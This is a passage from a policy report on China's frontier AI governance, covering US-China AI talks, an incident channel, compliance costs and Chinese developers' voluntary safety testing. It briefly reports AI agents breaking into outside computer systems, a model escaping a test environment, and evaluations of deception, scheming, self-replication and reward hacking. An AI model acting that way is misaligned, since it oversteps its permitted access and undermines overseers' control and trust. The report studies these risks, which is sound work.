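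Graylin and colleagues set out two interpretations of WAICO. Under the competitive interpretation, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Under the complementary interpretation, WAICO does work that the UN also wants, since Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI skills, data and affordable computing. Graylin thinks the competitive interpretation is right about China's intentions and the complementary one is right about WAICO's programme. The programme is easier to judge than the intentions, and it closely matches the proposed fund. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers and in technical work on evaluation standards instead of boycotting WAICO.

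In October 2026, the commerce ministry promised to help with exports between WAICO members. That was unusually quick domestic follow-through, but the help would make technology transfers easier rather than impose a safety duty.

### Talks with the United States, 2024 to mid-2026

At the Geneva talks of May 2024, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and White House and State Department officials led the American side. Asia Society says the channel collapsed after the change of administration in Washington mainly because neither team came from institutions that could evaluate models or had authority over them.

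Later in 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The pledge is political, with no published way to verify it, and covers only the decision to use the weapons. Either military could still use AI to analyse a possible attack and advise the leader who decides.

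After Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington did not issue a matching statement at the time. The first round took place in the United States that September during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive, which are standard diplomatic terms that reveal little about what was discussed.

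Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led that round, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網, 2026). He Lifeng outranks China's ministers and used to head the NDRC, so he is much better placed than a foreign ministry department to turn a promise into domestic instructions. But AI risks are now negotiated alongside tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks as well as the trade talks.

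### Two versions of the September agreement

The US and Chinese governments each published their own text after Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side. The last row of the table draws on Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
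|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "super intelligence" incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| The new term | The leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |

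Most of the differences are in vocabulary. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", whereas researchers normally use the term for machines far more capable than people. The American text therefore does not commit either side to talks about such machines in particular. China avoided adopting the term without contradicting Trump.

The two versions agree on the substance and omit the same details. Neither defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names the officials who would receive a warning. Both governments have promised to create a channel, but neither text requires a company to report anything to its own government.

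### What an incident channel would need

If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government. The US government could use the channel to explain what happened, but only if the company had told it about the break-in and the two sides had agreed that such incidents were serious enough to report.

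Triolo, a China technology specialist and one of Graylin's co-authors, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel.

Chinese cybersecurity rules already require network operators to report serious incidents, which could cover the hospital's side of this example. But China has no clear AI-specific rule requiring a developer to report that its model escaped from a test environment without damaging anyone's network. The disclosure duty in the NDRC's plans for legislation could fill this gap, depending on how the government defines an incident.

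A channel like this doesn't need much trust. Graylin and colleagues cite a WAIC session where participants used the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. The two navies remained adversaries but agreed on procedures to keep encounters from escalating. For AI, participants proposed common categories of incident, a shared reporting format and thresholds for deciding which cases are urgent.

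Some Chinese commentary has called for stricter terms. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to the state broadcaster, proposes that China and the United States define severe loss of control and agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Graylin, by contrast, had concluded in July that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support from Chinese officials, and that cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse was more promising. The summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents may have made loss of control easier to raise, though a single commentary is weak evidence of a change in policy.

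### The November talks

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This agenda item is the most relevant to China's lack of frontier rules. If the two sides agreed on a method for measuring how much a model helps with weapons, the CAC could add it to its existing tests, but an exchange of practices would not require it to. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) argued on 24 November that the talks should next address what developers must do before releasing a system.

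According to the American account, which Bessent gave on 20 November, Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go beyond the Lima pledge, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. Under the narrower version, an army could still let AI act alone in a small drone strike. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relies on the same interview, so it does not independently confirm the agreement. Xi's published call for AI to remain under human control was more general. Without a common text, it is too early to treat the reported agreement as a Chinese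 commitment on autonomous weapons.

The September texts included a promise of another round of the dialogue. On 21 November, 聯合新聞網 reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November the caption to Abiri's commentary still described it as due that month. Whether the round took place as planned remains unconfirmed.

### A Chinese-led study of 24 countries

The November 2026 study by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference compares how well countries have prepared for frontier AI risks. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the study. The researchers assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators in six dimensions, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They placed each country in one of five tiers on every indicator, from S (highest) to D (lowest), and counted S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

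The table gives the share of assessments in those two tiers for each dimension.

| Dimension | Share in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

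On several practical indicators, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries had stable arrangements. Only five reached the top two tiers on controlling deployment, a different group of five did so on data, supply chains and open-source models, and six did so on reporting incidents. The US-China channel would depend on a working domestic system for reporting AI incidents, which most of the sample lacks.

The study has no overall scores or rankings, so it provides no single measure of China's readiness. The tiers for each indicator are more informative, but their meaning depends heavily on the criteria. China is one of the study's eight upper-middle-income countries, which as a group did relatively well on institutions and monitoring and worse on accountability and international coordination. The group average is a poor guide to China's own performance because its AI industry is far larger than Thailand's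 or Mexico's.

A country can do well on the criteria without a binding rule on severe risks. For deployment control, it can reach the A tier if it has a filing or licensing system, a way to suspend services, and a record of suspending or restricting one. China's filing procedure could count as the filing system, although its main test standard does not cover weapons or loss of control. For agents, a country needs an official document that sets limits on permissions or requirements for human oversight, plus regulatory action such as a warning about a particular product. China's Opinions on agents and its warnings about OpenClaw appear to meet these criteria, though neither binds developers.

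The study's indicator for international participation also gives credit for joining UN processes, taking part in standards work and hosting conferences. That is reasonable in a broad study of readiness, but it makes the results a poor test of whether international activity leads to domestic rules. None of the study's 130 detailed checks specifically concerns mandatory tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control.

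The study's Chinese leadership is another reason for caution. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, and the contributors included CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, so people from the system under assessment helped assess it. The foreign co-lead and contributors provide some balance, and the published criteria let outsiders check individual judgments. The researchers warn against treating the sample as a ranking and note that a country may have an arrangement even if they found no public evidence of it. They also excluded military AI, the subject of the Lima and Shenzhen understandings.

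### Commitments and domestic follow-through

The next table compares the main commitments with what China did at home afterwards. The last column gives any evidence that the two are connected, because timing alone doesn't show that they are.

| Commitment | China's part | Binding on China? | Later domestic step | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Proposed it | No | AI Safety Governance Framework, as guidance | Strong: TC260 wrote the framework to carry out the Initiative |
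| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | No | CnAISDA, without regulatory powers | Good: interviews and documents trace CnAISDA to the summit |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Did not sign | No | Voluntary company pledge in December 2024 | Weak: similar subject |
| UN resolution on capacity building, 2024 | Led it | No | Training offers for developing countries | Moderate: same purpose |
| Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Affirmed by Xi | No | No published rule | None |
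| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | No | No binding frontier rule | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Issued at a conference China hosts | No | Second edition of the framework and a guide to AI emergencies | Weak: similar subjects |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025–26 | Supported both | No duty to adopt safety rules | No binding frontier rule | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | No | No binding frontier rule | None |
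| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Proposed, signed and ratified it | Yes, but with no reported frontier safety duty | Draft help with exports between members | Strong: the commerce ministry mentions WAICO |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Agreed | No published enforceable duty | NDRC plan for companies to disclose incidents | Weak: close in time and subject |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, 2026 | Agreed, on the American account | No published text | No published rule | None |

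China has not yet followed any of these commitments with a binding domestic requirement on severe risks. Most of the texts left domestic law to each government, so the lack of one is not necessarily a broken promise. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, has not passed a frontier AI law either.

When a domestic step followed an international promise, the timing alone does not show that the promise caused it. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before both the Initiative and the Bletchley summit, so the government could clearly regulate AI without an international prompt. Domestic policy can also influence international positions, as when the 2026 conference statement repeated demands that the Politburo had already made.

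An international promise and a domestic rule can also both result from a third event. The NDRC announced its disclosure plan less than six weeks after China agreed to the incident channel, but OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems that summer, which gave Chinese officials a good reason to want both. The NDRC could therefore have announced its plan when it did without ever considering the talks with Washington.

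The text of the eventual rule would be better evidence of whether the diplomatic agreement led to it. The agreement would be a likely cause if the rule made Chinese companies report the same kinds of incident that the two governments had chosen for their channel, within deadlines that suited the channel. If the rule only created a general duty to report accidents to a Chinese regulator, the cause would still be unclear.

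## What the rules cost Chinese developers

An obvious argument against adding severe risks to China's binding rules is the burden on Chinese developers. They are trying to catch up with American ones, and any test or form takes time they could spend on the next model. The evidence on how much the existing rules burden them is patchy. The CAC publishes how many services it has approved but not how long each one waited. Companies that list on a stock exchange warn investors about regulation, but only about what might happen. No published study appears to isolate the effect of the 2023 rules on generative AI.

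The rules place at least three different burdens on Chinese developers, and evidence about one is little help in judging the others.

| Cost | What a developer has to do in December 2026 | Evidence of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Content compliance | File a public service, keep banned content out and label output | Filing totals and warnings to investors |
| Severe-risk testing | Nothing specific; some tests are voluntary | None from a binding Chinese rule, since there isn't one |
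| Export licensing | Register exports of the AI technologies on the draft list | Very little, because registration began in October 2026 |

### What the filing totals reveal

The number of approved services has grown faster every year since the Interim Measures took effect. The totals below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025); two summaries by the regulatory news service MLex, *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026); and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The monthly averages and the number of new entries for 2026 are calculated from those totals.

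| Period | New services filed | Average per month | Total filed | New applications registered | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August to December 2023 | 64 | 14 | 64 | – | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 | 105 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 1,245 | 520 | 955 |

The pace also picked up within 2026. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives a total of 988 services at the end of June, 120 of them from May and June. That leaves 120 for the first four months, or 30 a month, compared with an average of about 63 a month from May to October. The totals don't show whether the CAC was working faster or more companies were applying.

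Filing has not stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots, but without it they might have launched more, or launched them sooner. The filing totals leave out companies that the CAC rejected, that gave up partway or that never applied. They are also a poor measure of the industry's size, since the number of filings equals neither the number of models nor the number of firms, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

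The columns on registered applications cover companies that build on someone else's model, which follow a lighter procedure. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government, explains the difference. A company with its own model applies through the provincial cyberspace office, which passes the case up to the national regulator. A company whose service calls a model that another firm has already filed only needs to register, which the local office handles, according to the CAC. A small company making a tutoring app can therefore avoid most of the burden by building on a filed model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. New registrations rose from 68 in May and June to 133 in July and August, and then to 224 in September and October. The July and August figure comes from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

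Developers also make a second filing, for the algorithm itself, under the older rules on recommendation algorithms. The Guangzhou guide lists four documents: a letter of commitment, a description of how the company handles its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. The legal deadline is ten working days after the service starts, so this filing need not delay a launch. The model filing is more likely to cause delay because it comes before launch.

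The length of that delay is hard to establish because the CAC's notices give the period in which a service completed its filing but not the date the company applied. Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot opened fully to the public in September 2023 after government approval, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024). The Measures had been in force for less than seven weeks by the end of that month, so the process could be quick for a large company in the first batch. A little-known start-up may have waited much longer.

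Updates seem to require less compliance work than a first filing. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing details of only one service out of more than 1,200. Developers replace their models far more often than that, so most updates evidently do not lead to a recorded change. This saves companies a lot of work, but it also means the CAC may have tested a much weaker model than the one people now use.

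The filing notices do not record penalties. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, mainly because of the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. The costs of complying with these content and industry rules do not indicate what a company would pay under a rule on weapons or loss of control.

### What companies tell investors

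Zhipu and MiniMax, two developers of large models, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. According to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*, Zhipu warned investors about burdens from at least six sets of rules, on subjects including censorship, data security and military use. The Biggish calls this the first time an AI company has quantified regulatory friction in a public filing. But counting regulations doesn't measure the burden they impose, which would require figures on money, staff or lost time.

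A summary of Zhipu's listing, published on the website saranormous, puts new regulatory burdens among the company's three most significant risks, along with competition and heavy dependence on other companies' computing infrastructure. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if something goes wrong later, so the warning is weak evidence that regulation has held Zhipu back, though it is good evidence that the company's lawyers thought about regulation.

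Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan and an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). If it employed 100 people solely on compliance, at 500,000 yuan each per year, they would cost 50 million yuan, or about 1.6% of the loss. The staffing figure is invented, but even several times as many people would not explain why Zhipu loses money. If the rules seriously harm a company like this, they probably do so by delaying its products or making them worse, and neither effect would appear as a separate item in its accounts.

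The burden also depends on what a company makes. MiniMax says in its listing document that its models generate text, video and audio. Its public services in China therefore have to label several kinds of output, while a company that sells only a text chatbot has to label just text.

### Why no study settles the question

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) claims that filing slows innovation and describes China's requirements as perhaps the most onerous on paper, compared with those of the European Union and the United States. As evidence, it cites China's registration of only 546 AI models by March 2024, including 70 large language models.

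This evidence is weak, because the filing scheme for generative AI was only seven months old at the time and any new register starts out small. The 546 must also include other kinds of system, since the CAC had approved only 188 generative services by August of that year, according to Cui. The argument also depends on a comparison with the number of registrations there would have been without the rules, which is unclear. The same paper suggests that start-ups "fly under the radar" as long as they have no large public presence. If so, the rules would hardly affect many of the companies that people worry about most.

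Angela Huyue Zhang (2023) took the opposite view in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, soon after the Measures took effect. She argued that the government was trying to strengthen the industry and that the Measures reflected this. Her argument is about intent, and officials who want to help an industry can still burden it by accident.

Growth figures since then are easier to reconcile with her view. Founders set up 55,000 generative AI companies in China in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that AI companies in that city alone raised more than 95 billion yuan in the same period. The rules evidently did not scare investors away. However, investors were also responding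 to a worldwide boom and to official support, such as the package of measures on AI agents that Beijing issued in July, so investment could have grown quickly in spite of the rules.

The closest thing to a proper test concerns a different set of rules, the antitrust guidelines that China issued for internet platforms in 2021. *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* studies their effects using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how affected and unaffected groups change over the same period. According to Platform Papers' *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, the researchers used data from 2020 to 2022 to compare 41 industries in which companies such as Alibaba and Tencent were prominent with 127 in which they were not. Relative to the unaffected industries, monthly investments fell by 22.66% and the entry of new firms by 17.37%, mostly because early-stage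 funding fell sharply.

So Chinese regulation can discourage start-ups, even when it should have helped them against larger rivals. But these estimates can't be applied to AI safety rules. Antitrust rules affect whether a big platform can buy a start-up or drive it out of the market, which matters a great deal to early investors, whereas a filing requirement mainly affects when a product can launch. The authorities were also cracking down on large technology companies in several other ways in 2021, so the estimates may include the effects of that wider campaign.

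A similar study of the 2023 rules would be difficult because there is no obvious comparison group. The Measures applied to public generative AI services nationwide from the same day. They came into force less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT, so any effect they had on investment is hard to separate from the surge of interest in the technology that followed.

### What the export draft could cost

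The draft export licensing list of October 2026 left developers with questions about foreign servers, foreign investors and how to count a model's parameters.

A company may serve foreign customers from China without a licence, but would need one to run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad. Suppose a Chinese developer has many customers in Brazil. Servers in São Paulo would give them faster responses, and might be easier to get than more chips at home. The commerce ministry has suggested that an automatic licence could cover running the model there. The developer would lose little if the licence took a few days, but if officials wanted a new application for every update, a developer that updates its model every few weeks would repeatedly have to wait for a licence.

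The interim registration duty applies when a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of a listed technology. It does not seem to cover a foreign fund that buys a small stake with no special rights, but a fund that can veto major decisions is harder to classify. If the final rules require a licence for sales like that of Manus to Meta, founders would find it harder to sell to foreign buyers. Early investors, who count on such sales to get their money back, may then pay less for their shares. This could become the draft's largest cost to start-ups, although nobody has measured it.

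A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters at a time, so whether it exceeds the draft's limit of 2 trillion parameters can depend on whether the count includes all of them or only the active ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, one of the models that ChinaTalk places above the limit, has 2.4 trillion parameters in total and, going by its name, uses 95 billion for each token. Its total is 20% over the limit, while its active parameters come to less than 5% of the limit.

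The parameter limit makes more sense if it counts total parameters rather than only active ones. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 2 trillion active parameters would exceed the draft's separate limit on training compute after about 8.3 trillion tokens, and large models now commonly train on more than that. A limit that counted only active parameters would therefore cover almost no models that the compute limit did not already cover.

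ChinaTalk notes that, as a side effect, the draft gives companies an incentive to rush out their largest models before the final list takes effect, because the controls exempt technology that is already public. This would be bad for safety, since the quickest way to gain time is to cut testing short. The commerce ministry could remove the incentive by publishing an early and firm date for automatic licences, so that developers know they will lose nothing by waiting.

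### How the authorities limit the burden

Chinese regulators have considered the burden on developers from the start. They dropped the 2023 draft's requirement that a chatbot's training data and output be "true and accurate", which Sheehan had called a potentially insurmountable hurdle. They also exempted research and internal use, so a laboratory can train and study a model for months before it has to file anything. If a product fails the content tests, the company has to delay the launch but can continue its research.

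Reusing the same tools also lowers developers' costs. The rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI all require developers to file with the same algorithm registry and assess their own security. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding that makes each later regulation easier to build. His point is about regulators, but it applies to companies too, because a firm that has filed once already has the staff and much of the paperwork. Adding a question about biological weapons to the existing form would cost less than a separate licensing system, although answering it properly would still take specialists.

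The main test standard is formally only recommended, which leaves the CAC some freedom in how strictly it applies each part, according to the translator's note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English translation of the standard. The final version adds detail on good practice, including procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. A company that followed these procedures strictly would have to check the ownership of an enormous amount of text. CSET doubts whether the stricter measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese developers replace their models. Companies may therefore spend less on compliance than the standard's text suggests.

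Developers still face some uncertainty about what the rules allow. *Missing Value Chain* noted in early 2024 that the status of models trained outside China, such as Meta's LLaMA, remained unclear under the Measures. A start-up that had built its product on LLaMA could not be sure it was allowed to launch the product. Strong Chinese open-weight models have since made this less of a problem.

The NDRC's plans for AI legislation are similarly cautious. In November 2026 it promised transition periods, guidance and sector-by-sector trial schemes to reduce the pressure of compliance, according to Báo Mới. A transition period mainly helps with costs that a company pays once, such as hiring a testing team. A trial scheme is more useful for a duty that nobody yet knows how to fulfil, and testing for loss of control is a good candidate. But if the scheme suspended the duty entirely for companies that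 joined, the most capable developers could be exempt just when their models most needed testing.

### Would binding frontier rules slow China's catch-up?

One argument is that mandatory tests for severe risks would put Chinese developers at a disadvantage. These developers compete by following the leaders closely, releasing quickly and publishing their models. The tests would delay each release, use up chips and occupy some of the best engineers. A failed test could keep a model off the market altogether. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary, so American rivals would not face the same delay.

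A fixed testing delay before each release would not make China fall further and further behind, as long as developers keep training their next model during the tests. A developer that releases a new model every four months and has to spend three weeks on tests before each release would release every model three weeks late. After five years, it would still be only three weeks late.

Tests that use computing power take it away from training. If they take 2% of a developer's computing power, and that power triples every year, the developer ends up about a week behind where it would otherwise have been. By comparison, the largest Chinese training runs would take about a year and a half to reach 10^26 operations at the same rate of growth. The 2% and the tripling are assumptions, but testing would have to take a share many times larger to matter as much as access to chips.

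The argument is much more persuasive about what happens after a model fails a test. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add filters, monitor its customers and launch a little later. A company that wants to publish the weights would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model, which may be difficult, or keep the weights private. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust, brand recognition and users around the world, at some cost in revenue. A rule that blocked even a few open releases would directly harm that strategy, and whether it is justified depends on how dangerous those particular releases are.

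### How many companies a rule would cover

Defenders of frontier rules reply that they would affect only a handful of companies. ChinaTalk's figures support them, though the result depends heavily on the threshold:

- At 10^26 training operations, California's threshold, the rule would have covered no released Chinese model as of October 2026.
- At 2 trillion parameters, the limit in the draft export list, the rule would cover three companies, and four more could join them with their next releases.
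- At 10^25 operations, the European threshold, the largest Chinese training runs would already count.

California also has a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, above which these developers must publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was roughly $100 million, so a Chinese copy of the law would not require it to have such a plan even if it trained a model above the compute threshold. It would still have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Tens of thousands of new companies that build applications would have no testing duties under any of these thresholds.

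Exempting small companies is sensible and addresses the worry about start-ups. It does much less for the worry about catching up, because the rule would still cover the handful of companies that are trying to catch up. Start-ups would also feel some of the delay, since many of them build on those companies' models. A threshold too high to cover any current developer would cause no delay, but the rule would have no effect until Chinese training runs grew. The choice of threshold therefore cannot remove the trade-off at the frontier.

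### Telling regulation apart from the chip shortage

A shortage of chips is the main alternative to the rules as an explanation for what holds Chinese developers back. Caixin Global reported that Zhipu and MiniMax both raised prices for access to their models in 2026, citing strong demand and limited computing capacity. A company that cannot serve its existing customers would gain little from launching its next model three weeks earlier.

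The reasons companies give may not be reliable. A Chinese company can safely blame a shortage of computing power, which also suggests that its product is popular, but if it publicly blamed the CAC it would be criticising the body that approves its products. Chip shortages also make the tests more expensive, because testing uses hardware that could be serving customers.

The scope of the rules makes it possible to partly separate their effects from those of the chip shortage. The Interim Measures regulate public services and do not limit how much computing power a company may use for training. They can delay a chatbot's launch, but the shortage of chips is a better and more direct explanation for the small size of Chinese training runs.

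Launch dates are harder to interpret, because a late product could be waiting for approval, for computing capacity or for engineers to finish it. Some Chinese developers publish a model's weights or offer it abroad as well as in a chatbot at home, and ordinary open releases have so far needed no approval. If the same model regularly reached foreign users weeks before it appeared in the Chinese product, the gap would be a rough measure of the delay from filing. Researchers would have to exclude cases where the company held back the Chinese version for commercial reasons. They would have little need for this comparison if the CAC published the dates of each application and approval.

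## What Chinese developers do about severe risks, and what tests of their models show

No Chinese rule requires developers to test their models for help with weapons or for loss of control, so such testing is voluntary. Seventeen companies promised in December 2024 to look for severe threats. Two years later, few publish results, and much of what outsiders know about the models comes from institutes that ran their own tests.

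### What the companies promised

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are among the signatories of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a pledge that CAICT announced. According to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*, the signatories promised dedicated safety teams, stronger data security and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promised to be open about what their frontier models can and cannot do, as Singer reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025).

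Singer thinks the commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others made in Seoul directly inspired the text, because the two are so similar. Some of the wording is identical. The creators of the Seoul commitments had approached several Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed. Singer's explanation is that China often adopts an international idea by first launching a domestic version, because a policy with Chinese roots has more lasting legitimacy at home.

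Companies that signed the Seoul commitments also agreed to identify red lines for dangerous abilities and to plan what they will do if a model crosses one. Neither Singer nor ZDNet Korea mentions such a promise in the Chinese text. If there is none, a company could red-team a model, find a dangerous ability, and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

Early compliance was poor. According to ZDNet Korea, a Concordia AI study of 13 leading Chinese developers, covering the year to June 2025, found that nine had published technical reports. Three of those gave specific safety results, and none gave results on weapons or loss of control. In October 2025, AI Frontiers judged that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. DeepSeek's absence from the July 2025 renewal is harder to interpret, because a company can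 keep its original commitments without signing again.

No public audit covers all 17 companies, but Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a useful case because it signed in Seoul. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results on cyber abilities, agent security or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai may have tested all three privately, but outsiders could not check.

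Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. That would explain why they do little about risks the law does not mention. Several of their interviewees also blamed American chip controls, which leave developers with less computing power for tests. A chip shortage may limit testing, but it does not prevent companies from publishing results they already have.

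### A framework with red and yellow lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is much closer to a decision rule. Their accompanying tests covered seven risks: cyber attack, biological and chemical misuse, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

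The researchers use two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk they consider intolerable.

| Zone | Test result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen the safeguards and control how people can use the model |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

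None of the Chinese or foreign models in the first round crossed a red line. The least reassuring result was on biology and chemistry, where the testers could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the analysis, but the five risks it covered did not include biological and chemical misuse.

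AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Shared software makes it easier for a foreign institute to repeat a test, which would help if governments ever tried to recognise each other's results. However, the framework is voluntary, and a company that adopted it would still decide which zone its model was in.

### What the companies publish

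SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, conducted the widest survey of disclosures. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%. Only nine models had a result by launch.

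The 3.6% figure understates disclosure for the most important models. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the total includes 116 research models and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a result for a main model to its other sizes. A company that thoroughly tested the largest of eight versions and published everything would score one out of eight. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, and it warned that the absence of a published result does not prove that no test was run.

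It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous abilities across cyber attack, biology and loss of control. The lack of such tests cannot be explained by the models being small or old.

Five leading developers have disclosed quite different things. The table draws on Arab48, AI Safety in China, Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). "Reward hacking" means that a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task instead of doing it properly.

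| Company | Public information by late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A general account of its safety evaluations and risk management, and ways of reducing reward hacking by agents | A description of a process gives outsiders no result to check |
| Alibaba | A research paper on reward hacking in coding agents | Research on a problem is not a test of a product |
| Moonshot | Steps to curb cyber offence by its Kimi models | The reports date from October, three months after Kimi K3 came out |
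| Z.ai | A staged release of GLM-5.3 and a list of software flaws the model had found | Z.ai later removed the list |
| ByteDance | A new department for AI data and safety, according to press reports | Much of its known work is on data quality |

ByteDance's department ranks alongside the company's AI model team and Douyin, its short-video app. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility at TikTok. But the department grew out of a data team from 2023, and TechNode describes its work as finding, generating, cleaning and grading data for models. In October 2026 Colville also reported that ByteDance was expanding AI safety testing. The department may come to matter for severe risks, but its existence alone is weak evidence that ByteDance tests for them.

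### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai went further than its Chinese rivals in August 2026, when it launched GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights because of the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent two weeks during the delay evaluating the model with vetted security partners. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the flaws at issue included some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs.

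A delay like this gives software maintainers time to fix flaws before attackers have the model, but two weeks is short because many organisations take much longer to install a fix. The delay also does not make the published model less capable, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify the model once the weights were public. Still, the company delayed a release over a severe risk when no Chinese rule specifically required it to, which shows that a short delay is commercially possible.

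Z.ai said its list of software flaws contained only those that were already public, but then took the list down and announced that future findings would go through state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as a sign that the government can close a company's disclosure channels. Chinese authorities may therefore know much more about these models than the public does.

### What the scorecards measure

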